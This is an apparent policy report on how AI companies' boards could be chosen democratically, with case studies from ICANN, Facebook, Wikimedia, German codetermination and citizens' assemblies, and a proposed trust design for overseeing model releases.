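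But both chief executives still decide first, and their employees produce most of the evidence that the overseers see. Aprill warns that outsiders can't easily tell how well a company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. A committee that never halts a release may have found nothing wrong, won changes in private, or trusted the chief executive too much.

Overseers can be independent of investors without being answerable to anyone else. If Anthropic's trustees approved of a reckless release, the people at risk could not remove them or appeal the decision. OpenAI's agreements at least give two elected officials grounds to go to court. Anthropic was never a charity, and its trustees answer mainly to one another.

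## How could a company's board be chosen democratically, and what do earlier attempts show?

In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was working on a plan for "wide swaths of the world" to elect the members of a new governance board, but OpenAI has never held such an election. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why the people in charge got to decide what happened to him. Marcus's *Sam Altman, then and now* reprints the remark, in which Altman did not say who would vote, how many seats they would fill, or whether the board would govern OpenAI or AI in general.

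In 2023 Altman called for every person on earth to join a deliberative conversation about the limits of AI, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*. He also imagined governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that developers would follow, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*. Neither idea would have given anyone outside OpenAI a vote on its board. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee of its own directors, including Altman, and Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world".

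### Five ways to fill the seats

A company that wanted to keep Altman's promise could choose from several designs. In the table, the charter is the company's founding document, and a golden share lets its holder block particular decisions.

| Design | Who chooses | Legal instrument | Powers | Who can remove members | Easiest way to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or user election | Citizens or verified users | A special share, voted as they direct | Those of ordinary directors | Voters, at the next election or by recall | Organised groups and fake accounts |
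| Employee election | All staff | A national law, or a second chamber written into the charter | A veto over major decisions | Staff | Paying staff in company shares |
| Lottery | Chance, within quotas | Rights of consent written into the charter | A veto over a short list of decisions, or all the board's powers | Nobody, except for misconduct, until their terms end | One-sided briefings |
| Appointment by an elected body | A parliament or government | A statute or a golden share | Those of ordinary directors, sometimes with a veto | Whoever appointed them | Party patronage |
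| Trust with democratically chosen trustees | Voters, or a panel chosen by lot, pick trustees, who pick directors | One special share that the trust holds | Electing and dismissing directors | Trustees remove directors, and voters or the panel remove trustees | Control over the list of candidates |

An election among users is the simplest to organise, because a company already has their accounts and can send them ballots. But it leaves out people who have never used the company's models, even though those models might harm them. The company would also control the messages voters saw before voting.

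The political sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants AI companies to have two chambers, one representing investors and the other elected by employees to represent workers. Ferreras (2025) argues in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* that regulators will always lag behind because people inside AI companies know much more and learn it much sooner. She would therefore give the people who build the models the power to object. The two chambers would jointly elect the company's top managers, and both would have to approve any major strategic decision.

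This design works best when the chambers want different things. Employees might well veto a military contract that investors liked. But at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, both chambers could gain from releasing a risky but profitable model. OpenAI's staff had a share sale coming up when they forced Altman's return in 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* favours more power for employees but accepts that they can't be relied on to act in the public interest when a few of them stand to make a lot of money. It also calls for any system to include support staff and testers as well as elite engineers.

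The same document describes a milder way to empower employees. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created a class of employee stock with ten times the votes of common stock. Over time, employees could gain control of the board without a second chamber. But employees who own more of these shares get more votes, so workers don't have an equal say.

Landemore and Tasioulas would choose people by lot from all over the world to replace a company's appointed directors or sit alongside them. If an assembly of 100 people replaced the board, each member would become legally responsible for approving accounts, hiring executives and overseeing the business. If the assembly instead joined the board with one vote among ten, the other directors could ignore it.

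A third version would avoid both problems. The ordinary directors would run the company, but the charter would require the assembly's consent for a few decisions, such as releasing a model above a certain level of risk. Delaware law lets a charter give some of the board's powers to other people. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a less powerful body, a rotating council of experts and members of the public that might hold one board seat.

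Volkswagen already has board members appointed by an elected body. The German state of Lower Saxony owns a large stake in the company and can appoint two members of its supervisory board. At an AI company, the main danger of such appointments is that the state would gain control of the technology. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a campaign document, calls for public ownership stakes but opposes making AI answer "to whoever won the last election". It proposes holding the stakes as golden shares or in trusts, under participatory institutions that no administration controls.

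A trust would resemble Anthropic's present structure, except that the public would have some way to choose and remove the trustees. The public could influence the company without electing its directors, so the trustees could choose directors with relevant expertise. The disadvantage is that voters would have only indirect influence. A voter who disliked a release would have to persuade the trustees to replace directors, and the new directors would have to overrule the chief executive.

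### ICANN's worldwide election

Internet users have elected company directors before, at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the domain names and addresses computers use to find each other. ICANN began work in 1998, and the original plan gave individual users nine board seats, as many as technical and commercial groups would have. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, the board later decided to start by letting users fill five of the 19 seats. The board first wanted users to elect a council that would choose the directors, but it agreed to direct elections after campaigners objected at a meeting in Cairo.

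Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join for free. ICANN posted a code to each applicant, who had to enter it online before voting. It had set a minimum of 5,000 members because many people doubted that the public would care about domain names. More than 158,000 people applied, and ICANN's system couldn't handle the demand, so many others failed to register. By October 2000, 76,502 people had completed the process, and 34,035 of them voted, a turnout of 44 per cent (ICANN, 2000).

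In ICANN's election, each of five regions elected one director. In Africa 130 people voted, and in Asia and the Pacific 17,745 did, so an African vote carried about 136 times as much weight. The designers accepted this because voters from one populous country might otherwise have filled every seat. They expected a later worldwide ballot to fill the other four seats, which would have made votes somewhat more equal, but ICANN never held it. The designers of a worldwide election for an AI company's board would also have to choose between equal votes and a seat for every region.

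The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, found the contest largely open, competitive and transparent, but could not establish whether the list of voters was accurate or the codes were secure. Its observer had also sat on the committee that designed the election, so its favourable assessment was not entirely independent.

North American voters elected Karl Auerbach, who wanted to reform ICANN, to its board. He asked for its corporate records in November 2000, shortly after his election. Managers delayed for nine months, then offered him access if he signed a policy letting ICANN decide what he could see and copy. Auerbach sued with the help of the digital rights group EFF. In 2002, with his term due to end that autumn, a Californian judge ordered ICANN to hand over the records within a week.

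By then the board had decided against another election. In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called elections by an unknown, self-selected membership "fatally flawed". In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), he argued that the world had no common list of voters and no consistent way to verify identity, which left elections open to fraud and capture. Three years of argument about elections had also used up much of the small organisation's money and staff time. Lynn proposed a board of 15, with governments nominating five members.

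Some of this criticism was fair, since a few thousand organised people could have won a region and ICANN couldn't have told whether they were real. But letting governments nominate board members would have raised a different problem, because many governments are not democratic. Lynn conceded that governments vary, but thought they had a better claim to represent the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters".

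In March 2002, ICANN's directors voted in Accra to reject global elections for the time being and endorse local user groups instead. The resolution passed 14 to 1, with two abstentions, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002). Auerbach voted against it, and Andy Mueller-Maguhn, whom European voters had elected, abstained. The other three elected directors voted in favour. One of them, Ivan Moura Campos, warned that voting without real participation was "at best a smoke screen and at worst dangerous".

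The directors also rejected two attempts to keep users on the board during the reforms. A motion to provide for successors to the elected directors failed by 12 votes to 5. Another, to extend the elected directors' terms if the reforms ran late, failed by 13 votes to 3. In June the board adopted a reform plan (ICANN, *Evolution and Reform*, 2002).

The 76,502 members had no say in any of this. Californian law gives the formal members of a non-profit certain rights, but BTW Media explains that ICANN's bylaws stated that its voters were not members in that legal sense, so they had only the rights the board gave them. According to ICANN (2002), the committee that planned the reforms also rejected a "super-Board" that could reverse the directors' decisions. It recommended an ombudsman and non-binding arbitration instead.

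ICANN later restored some outside control, but gave it to organisations rather than individual users. Organisations that represent users now choose one of its 16 voting directors, according to BTW Media. A group of ICANN's constituent bodies, called the Empowered Community, can inspect records, remove directors, recall the whole board and reject changes to the bylaws, according to ICANN. These powers are much stronger than those voters had in 2000.

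### Facebook's impossible quorum

Facebook has let its users vote on its rules, but not on who its directors were. In 2009, after complaints about new terms of use, it asked users to choose between two sets of governing documents. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of its 200 million active users took part. Just over 600,000 people voted, about 0.3 per cent. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook planned to adopt the voters' choice anyway. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company also promised to lower the threshold. Some researchers had already called the vote "democracy theatre".

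The threshold was still 30 per cent when Facebook held another vote in June 2012. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*, 342,632 of about 900 million users voted, and the company treated the result as advisory.

Later that year, Facebook proposed to end user voting. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a final vote, The Daily Dot reported. In December, 88 per cent of voters chose to keep the existing documents (589,141 to 79,731). But the quorum was now about 300 million people, nearly 450 times the turnout. Facebook adopted the new documents, which removed the voting clause, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012).

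Facebook had a reason to want a quorum. Without one, 334,437 people, or about one user in 3,000, could have won the December vote, and an advertiser or a political campaign might have organised that many. But with the quorum, a vote on a privacy policy needed a turnout larger than the population of all but a few countries. The quorum also rose automatically as Facebook grew, from 60 million voters in 2009 to 300 million in 2012.

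Choosing voters by lot would avoid this problem. If Facebook had drawn 1,000 users at random and persuaded most of them to take part, no campaign could have swung the vote by turning out its supporters, and the company wouldn't have needed a quorum in the hundreds of millions. Opposition might have been lower than 88 per cent, since people who bother to vote on a company's terms probably dislike them more than most users do.

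A better electorate would have made little difference if Facebook had still decided what users voted on. The December proposal combined ending the votes with changes to email filtering and to data sharing with Instagram, so nobody could vote on each change separately. Facebook said the old system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). This was a good reason to change how comments triggered a vote, but a weaker reason to abolish voting.

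### Wikipedia's elected trustees

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has had board members chosen by its volunteers since 2004. Under rules it adopted in 2020, the board can have up to 16 trustees. Volunteers and their affiliated organisations choose eight, the board appoints seven others for their expertise, and one seat belongs to Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. In 2021, 6,873 people from 214 of the foundation's wikis voted to fill four seats.

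Far fewer people vote than read Wikipedia, but the Wikimedia Foundation has an unusually clear electorate. Voters normally qualify by making a minimum number of edits, so most of them know the project well, and creating thousands of fake voters would take a lot of work. An AI company has no obvious equivalent. Its heaviest users are mostly paying customers, and a vote based on usage would give businesses more influence than people who pay nothing or choose not to use the product.

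Volunteers nominate these trustees, but the board formally appoints them and can remove them. In December 2015 it voted 8 to 2 to remove James Heilman, a Canadian doctor whom volunteers had elected a few months earlier. Heilman said he had pressed for more openness about a planned search project, while other trustees said they had lost confidence in him. Volunteers elected him again in 2017. The episode shows that a board that can remove its elected members can overrule an election, although voters can choose the same person again at the next one.

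Wikimedia has held board elections for more than 20 years, while ICANN held a worldwide vote only once. The most likely explanation is that the Wikimedia Foundation needs its voters, because volunteers write Wikipedia and could stop. Frontier AI companies depend on their users for money, but losing any one user would not hurt them much, and most people affected by a model give the company nothing they could withhold.

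### Employee directors in Germany and Norway

Employee directors are the most widely tested form of elected board member. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give employee representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a casting vote in a tie. German companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees must give employee representatives a third of the seats. In Norway, employees at a company with more than 50 staff can demand up to a third of the seats.

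Companies with employee directors differ from others in size and other ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) used a change in German law to avoid this problem. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 generally had to reserve a third of their board seats for employees, however small they were, but those founded later were exempt if they had fewer than 500 employees. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so differences between them probably came from the employee directors.

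The researchers found that employee directors had no effect on wages and that companies with them invested more in buildings and machinery. Critics had predicted that investors would put in less money if they had to share control. These findings are good evidence that a minority of elected directors doesn't ruin a business, and equally good evidence that the minority can't redirect much of the company's money to the people who elected it.

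Studies from two Nordic countries found something similar. Norwegian workers earn more at companies with employee directors, but Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, attribute this to such companies tending to be larger and more unionised. After accounting for size and unionisation, they found that the directors themselves made little or no difference. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, examined a Finnish law of 1991 and found small benefits at most. Their interviews and surveys suggested that worker representation mainly helped workers and employers share information and did little to increase workers' power.

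None of these studies tested Ferreras's proposal. Most of the employee directors they covered held a minority of board seats, and none had a separate chamber with a veto. The researchers measured pay, investment and job quality, but not whether the directors stopped a company from harming outsiders.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that a board can have a majority of elected or publicly appointed members and still fail to learn what the company's engineers are doing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in millions of diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Employees had chosen ten of the 20 members of its supervisory board and the state of Lower Saxony had chosen two more, so private investors had chosen fewer than half. Those 12 members may not have known about the software. Employees and the state also had an interest in selling cars.

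### Meta's Oversight Board, an appointed comparison

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, has more power over individual decisions than the users who voted on Facebook's rules had, though none of its members are elected. Meta funds the board through an independent trust, to which it initially gave $130 million. Meta also chose the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries.

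Meta has to comply when the board rules that it should remove or restore a post, unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's recommendations for policy changes. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video it had left up in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

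Meta does act on many recommendations. According to the board's annual report for 2022, Meta had carried out or reported progress on around two-thirds of the 191 recommendations it had received by early April 2023. That measure is generous because it includes work that Meta only says it has begun, and it counts a small clarification of the rules the same as a major change in policy. Still, the figure suggests that a permanent body with its own staff can win a steady series of changes, partly because it can return to a subject and ask what has happened.

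On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to delay or block the changes. In April it criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily" and for not publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. The board could still decide individual cases, but under looser rules that it hadn't chosen.

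For an AI company, a similar arrangement might let an outside board decide whether the company had wrongly closed a customer's account, while the chief executive decided which models to build and release. Choosing the board's members democratically would strengthen its claim to represent the public, but wouldn't extend its powers to those larger decisions.

### The features that mattered

A minority of seats mostly gave representatives information and a chance to argue. ICANN's five elected directors could not have saved the elections by themselves, and the German evidence suggests that holding a third of the seats changes fairly little. A majority helps only if its members vote together. Three of ICANN's five elected directors voted to give up elections, so the resolution would have passed even if the five had made up the whole board. If the public wants to protect a particular decision,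 it needs a charter that protects that decision directly, as well as seats on the board.

Access to information mattered at least as much as votes. Auerbach spent most of his term trying to see records he was legally entitled to see. At an AI company, the most important records are the results of safety tests. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, points out that OpenAI's chief executive controls the information its directors would need to overrule him. Caputo suggests having the board ratify appointments to the internal safety groups and protecting the groups' members from dismissal.

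He also wants their funding to come from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He borrows this idea from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which funds itself with interest on the securities it owns and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. ICANN's elections had no such protection, and their cost became one of the arguments against them. The trust for Meta's Oversight Board offers more protection, although the board will eventually need more money from Meta to continue.

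Whether these arrangements lasted depended mostly on who had the power to abolish them. Facebook's managers could remove the voting clause after a week of voting, and ICANN's directors could let the elected seats lapse. German and Norwegian companies can't abolish employee directors because the right to them is set by law. Some German companies avoid the rules, for example by converting to a European company before they reach the size at which the law would require more employee seats, but they have to plan this years ahead.

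Caputo thinks that outside regulation would still be necessary even if AI companies adopted his reforms, and that oversight by a democratic government remains the better way to serve the public.

### One design in detail

The following design for an AI company uses a trust with democratically chosen trustees and adds the protections that ICANN and Facebook lacked. The numbers are illustrative.

- Electorate. Every year, organisers draw 240 people by lot from the world's population. In proportion to population, about 43 would come from India, 41 from China and 10 from the United States. They meet, question candidates and vote by secret ballot.
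- Trustees. The panel chooses three trustees a year for single terms of three years, so there are always nine. Anyone can apply. An independent body checks applicants for conflicts of interest but can't reject them for their opinions.
- Legal instrument. The trust holds one special share in a Delaware public benefit corporation. The share elects five of the company's nine directors, while ordinary shareholders elect three and employees elect one. The chief executive attends meetings but has no vote.
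- Powers. The board makes ordinary decisions by majority. To release a model above a set level of capability, or to start training one, the company also needs the consent of three of the trust's five directors. If they don't reply, the answer is no.
- Emergencies. The chief executive can suspend a model at any time. Any two of the trust's directors can also suspend one for 14 days, after which the suspension lapses unless the board confirms it.
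- Information. The trust's directors hire their own evaluators, whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The company must hand over any record they request within five days.
- Budget. The company pays ten years of funding into an endowment at the start. At $30 million a year, that would be $300 million, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.
- Removal. Six of the nine trustees can dismiss a director the trust elected, with written reasons. Two-thirds of a panel can dismiss a trustee.
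- Abolition. The company can't change these rules, merge, move to another state or transfer its most capable models without the consent of seven trustees and two-thirds of a new panel.

The last rule has to mention both mergers and transfers of models. Delaware law usually gives the holders of a class of shares a vote on amendments that would harm their rights, but a company can sometimes remove those rights through a merger instead. A company could also move its models elsewhere and leave the trust in control of a shell company.

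The selection of trustees would be hard to capture quickly. If a government pressured every panel member from China, it would control about 17 per cent of the votes, which is too few to block a two-thirds decision. A flawed panel could choose only three trustees, so it would take flawed panels two years in a row to choose a majority. The weakest point is probably the candidates, because a well-funded company could encourage its friends to apply and help them prepare.

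Directors elected by the trust would have the same legal duties as other directors. They would have to inform themselves before deciding, avoid conflicts of interest and keep confidential information secret. They would owe their duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, not to the panel that had indirectly chosen them, so the panel couldn't order them to vote a certain way and they couldn't promise to obey it.

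Directors of a public benefit corporation could still vote against a profitable release if they judged that the model put outsiders in serious danger, because the interests they must balance include those of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The charter could protect them further by stating that they may put avoiding severe risks to the public ahead of profit. The company should also insure them, since few teachers or retired engineers could pay to defend a lawsuit from investors.

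Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model, but four of the trust's five directors oppose the release. The fifth supports it, as do the three shareholder directors and the employee director, giving it five votes out of nine. That would be enough on an ordinary board, but the release fails here because the charter also requires the consent of at least three of the trust's directors. Shareholders couldn't remove the four who opposed it, and the chief executive couldn't cut off their evaluators' pay.

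The employees could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did. The employee director gives them a formal way to object first, and the trust's directors could try to persuade some of them by publishing their reasons. But a charter can't force engineers to stay, or prevent a government from ordering the company to withhold a model that the directors had approved.

Founders who control a company's votes have little reason to accept such a design. One Project thinks that public stakes in AI companies will most likely come from a crisis, when a company needs a bailout or a regulatory rescue and a government can demand something in return. Legislatures could also require public directors at the largest AI companies, much as Germany required employee directors. Without a crisis or a law, the public would depend on founders giving up control voluntarily, and Altman was still a member of OpenAI's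 new safety committee eight years after his remark.

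## Do governments act on what citizens' assemblies recommend?

A citizens' assembly might persuade a government to pass a law requiring AI companies to share control. Governments have asked assemblies for advice on subjects from abortion to climate change, and some have followed it much more closely than others. Estimates of how closely they followed it also vary depending on who does the counting.

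### Counting recommendations

Uptake is the share of a body's recommendations that those in power carry out. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations about AI, and the government adopts 4 as written, adopts 8 in a weaker form and rejects 8. Uptake is 20 per cent if only the unchanged recommendations count, and 60 per cent if the weakened ones count too. If ministers had already planned 5 of the 12 before the assembly met, the assembly led to at most 7 new policies, or 35 per cent of its recommendations.

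None of these figures weights recommendations by importance. A government could accept 19 requests for better public information, reject a proposal to require licences for releasing frontier models, and report an uptake of 95 per cent. Timing also affects the figures. Governments may carry out the easiest proposals first, which makes early figures look better, but laws and budgets take years, which makes them look worse.

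### France's 149 proposals

The best-known dispute over whether a government acted on an assembly's recommendations concerns France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Macron suspended a fuel tax after mass protests, and a few months later he announced a convention of 150 people chosen by lot, with a budget of €5.4 million, according to Grist. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways of cutting French emissions by 40 per cent before 2030, and they proposed 149 measures.

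Macron had promised to send the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to ministers who could act directly. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, writes that he later gave himself the right to reject some. He turned down three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that he committed to the other 146.

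Many of those 146 recommendations changed in negotiations with ministers and lobbyists. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in four hours, but France's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. They also wanted to make ecocide (severe damage to the environment) a crime, but the government created a lesser offence instead, as Natura Sciences reports.

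Courant, a political scientist who observed the convention, counted how many of its recommendations the government had accepted by June 2021. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) counted how many it had implemented several years later. The table applies three scoring rules to their figures.

| How to score a modified proposal | Courant, 2021 | Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 |
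|---|---|---|
| As a rejection | 10% | 20% |
| As half a success | 28.5% | 45.5% |
| As a success | 47% | 71% |

One could therefore cite a serious study to put the convention's uptake at either 10 or 71 per cent. Part of the gap depends on when uptake was measured. The bill that Courant examined contained no tax on heavy cars, for example, but France began to charge one in 2022. The tax applied to cars above 1,800 kilograms, while the members had proposed a threshold of 1,400, so it counts as a success only if weakened versions of proposals are included.

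Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation, which supports the suspicion that it chose the easier proposals. But they also found that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention met, so in those cases the government can't simply have been carrying out its existing plans. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study and a network devoted to climate assemblies published it, so both organizations had some interest in finding an impact.

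More detailed recommendations fared better, but adding detail may not improve a proposal's chances. Legal and technical experts worked closely with the members, and a proposal may have gained detail because officials already considered it workable.

At their last session, in February 2021, the members gave the government 3 out of 10. Macron had promised not to filter their proposals, so even weakening one broke his promise. He had also promised a referendum on their proposal to add the preservation of biodiversity to the constitution, but he dropped it. He couldn't have delivered that referendum alone, because in France both chambers of parliament must agree on the text of an amendment before voters can decide on it.

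Ministers also had some fair reasons to hesitate. The convention split its members into five groups of 30, which heard different experts, and most members voted on measures they had not examined themselves. According to Courant, an official from the ecology ministry spoke to the whole convention for 50 minutes, while a speaker who favoured shrinking the economy got five minutes.

### Ireland's referendum on abortion

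Ireland's assembly had a narrower task. Since 1983 the constitution had given the unborn an equal right to life, and only a referendum could change that. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 people chosen by lot and chaired by a judge, and made abortion its first topic. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals for several months, and the government then called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed to let parliament legalise abortion.

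The government had not promised to accept the assembly's advice, but Irish parliamentary procedure obliges it to respond, as Citizen Network's *Citizens assemblies and deliberative democracy* explains. The referendum answers Lafont's objection about blind deference, because the voters had the final say.

Citizen Network credits grassroots movements with starting the process. Campaigners had worked for years to change the law, and Ireland might have legalised abortion without an assembly. The assembly may have mattered mainly because it showed that the public would support a more liberal law than most politicians had dared to propose.

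Voters can also reject an assembly's recommendations in a referendum. In 2020 and 2021, another Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's wording on the family and on women's duties in the home. The government put two amendments to voters in March 2024, and they rejected both by more than two to one. The government's amendment on care was weaker than the assembly wanted, so its defeat does not show whether voters would have rejected the assembly's own proposal.

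### A president who followed advice he hadn't wanted

In an unusual case, South Korea's government acted against its own declared policy on the recommendation of a citizens' panel. Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. After he became president in 2017, his government suspended the work, asked a representative group of citizens to decide, and said it would respect their answer. The 471 participants studied the question for about a month, and 59.5 per cent of them voted to finish the reactors. Moon's cabinet resumed construction within days.

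Moon's promise was easier to keep than Macron's. It concerned one question with two possible answers, and the cabinet could carry out either without a new law. The public would have noticed if Moon had broken his word. Macron could accept, dilute or postpone each of 149 proposals separately, and the public had to wait for researchers to tally what he had done with them.

Moon may also have welcomed a reason not to cancel the project, since builders had finished more than a quarter of it and cancelling would have cost a great deal of money. Even so, this is about as close as any national government has come to letting a representative group decide a major question about technology.

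### Permanent bodies in East Belgium and Paris

All these assemblies met because a government wanted them to. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, removed that condition in 2019, when its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members, chosen by lot for 18-month terms. The council picks topics and convenes separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people to deliberate on them. Residents can suggest a topic if 100 people sign their proposal. Parliament must then debate the assemblies' recommendations, and both parliament and the government must give reasons for any they reject.

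Paris has had a permanent assembly since 2021. Its 100 members, also chosen by lot, serve for a year and can draft a "citizen bill" for the city council to vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted one on homelessness.

Neither body can pass a law. Politicians can overrule any recommendation and could abolish either body by repealing the rules that created it. But they can no longer avoid an awkward subject by not asking for recommendations on it.

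Only a small fraction of experiments in public participation anywhere have become permanent, Fiket, Allegretti and Pudar Drasko (2026) report in *Towards an Innovative Democracy*, their introduction to a set of new studies on how this happens. They base this mostly on published academic articles, which they note may overlook some cases. In one of those studies, Veri and Stojanović find that regional bodies last better in federal countries, where there are more places to try them. East Belgium fits this pattern, but Paris is an exception because France is not a federal country.

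Requiring participation by law doesn't guarantee that it has any influence. In the same collection, Ravazzi examines Italy's legally regulated public debates on large infrastructure projects between 2021 and 2023. The law gave the debates legitimacy and made project designers explain themselves better, but it also turned the debates into an administrative procedure in which people paid more attention to the steps than to the substance. Goldfrank, Ross and Welp compare three Latin American institutions and conclude that support from the wider political system matters more than formal rules.

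The table sets the cases side by side.

| Body | Members | What the government promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2017 | 99 | To respond | A referendum changed the constitution |
| South Korea, reactors, 2017 | 471 | To respect the answer | The cabinet resumed construction |
| France, climate, 2019–2020 | 150 | To pass proposals on "without filter" | The government accepted some and weakened or rejected many |
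| East Belgium, since 2019 | 24, plus 25–50 for each topic | To debate proposals and explain refusals | The council chooses its own topics |
| Paris, since 2021 | 100 | To vote on citizen bills | The city adopted a bill on homelessness |

Broader reviews don't yet show how often assemblies affect what governments do. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* summarises 66 studies from 24 countries in 19 findings, each supported by at least three studies. This is good evidence that assemblies can affect governments, but researchers have more reason to study famous assemblies, so the ones studied may not be typical. Griessler (2026) found that climate assemblies are still the exception in Europe and that recommendations from public participation did not always become policy.

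### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

In 2026, Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 residents, held what its organisers consider the first American civic assembly on AI. The assembly considered how the county government should use the technology. The county can decide which AI tools its staff use, but it has no say over which models OpenAI or Anthropic release.

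The organiser, a non-profit programme called Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 invitations and selected 40 residents. Thirty-two people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final stage, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive had addressed the assembly. Some accounts instead give 40 as the number who deliberated. Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours of work, and five foundations paid for the project.

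A recommendation needed 80 per cent support, and 35 of more than 50 passed. They included these:

- Humans should always make the final decision.
- County staff should disclose when they have used AI to answer a resident's email.
- The county should audit its AI systems, and audit the riskier ones on a different schedule.
- Residents should have legal recourse if someone leaks their data.
- A permanent "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees should classify systems by risk.

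One failed proposal was to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department. It got 79 per cent of the vote, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of passing.

Several participants asked why they never heard from county staff. The county executive had kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence, although councilmember Nate Nehring had wanted the IT department to attend. As a result, members had to write rules for staff they couldn't question. Other participants wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept steering them back to the remit. A few members wrote environmental proposals on their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to attach these as an appendix.

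Accounts differ on what the county had promised. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, from the organisation that Civic Genius belongs to, says only that the council would "formally receive" the recommendations. KNKX reported that councilmembers would consider adopting them into law. Only *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, the Herald, described what amounts to a duty to reply. It expected the council to state which proposals it would carry out, and why or why not.

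Assembly members were due to present their report on 8 July, and the Snohomish County Council recognised their work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). No council vote to adopt any of the 35 recommendations has been reported since then. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a November event with two councilmembers, describes the recommendations but no action on them. A first progress report would have been due in September under the timetable that DemocracyNext advises.

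It is too early to call this a failure, because a county needs time to draft ordinances and hold hearings. Councilmember Jared Mead, who sponsored the assembly with Nehring, expected from the start that the council would adopt only some of the proposals. But he said he would be disappointed "if we just look at these policy recommendations and file them away" (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*).

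The council did act on a related subject less than three weeks after the assembly's final vote. On 24 June, it approved *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (Snohomish County Council, 2026), which stopped new applications for data centres in the unincorporated parts of the county. The ordinance's stated reason is the need to update land-use rules, and nothing is known to connect it with the assembly, though a generous count might credit it to the members who wrote the environmental appendix.

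### National and European consultations on AI

Larger governments have mostly consulted the public about AI without giving it a share in the decision. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it brought together 60 residents chosen by lot. Negotiators had by then agreed on the EU's AI Act, so the residents could influence only what came after it. In another study that Fiket and colleagues introduce, Petit and Oleart observed the EU's own citizens' panels on virtual worlds and AI. They call the panels "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used them to make EU policymaking look more legitimate. Observation is a good way to study how officials ran and presented the panels, but it can't rule out that a panel influenced a policy later.

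The more common method is an open call for written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such calls:

- Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, or about 19 per million inhabitants. Individuals sent 36 per cent of those it published. Roundtables and an online town hall drew another 549 attendances.
- The United States received 326 comments, about one per million inhabitants, on whether to allow AI models with downloadable weights. Individuals sent 74 per cent of them.
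- Colombia received 73 responses to its plan for ethical AI, or between one and two per million. Academics sent 42 of them.

None of the three governments widely advertised their requests for comments, and Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials did not appear responsive to the comments they received. Respondents volunteered rather than being selected by lot, so the results mostly show what interested people think.

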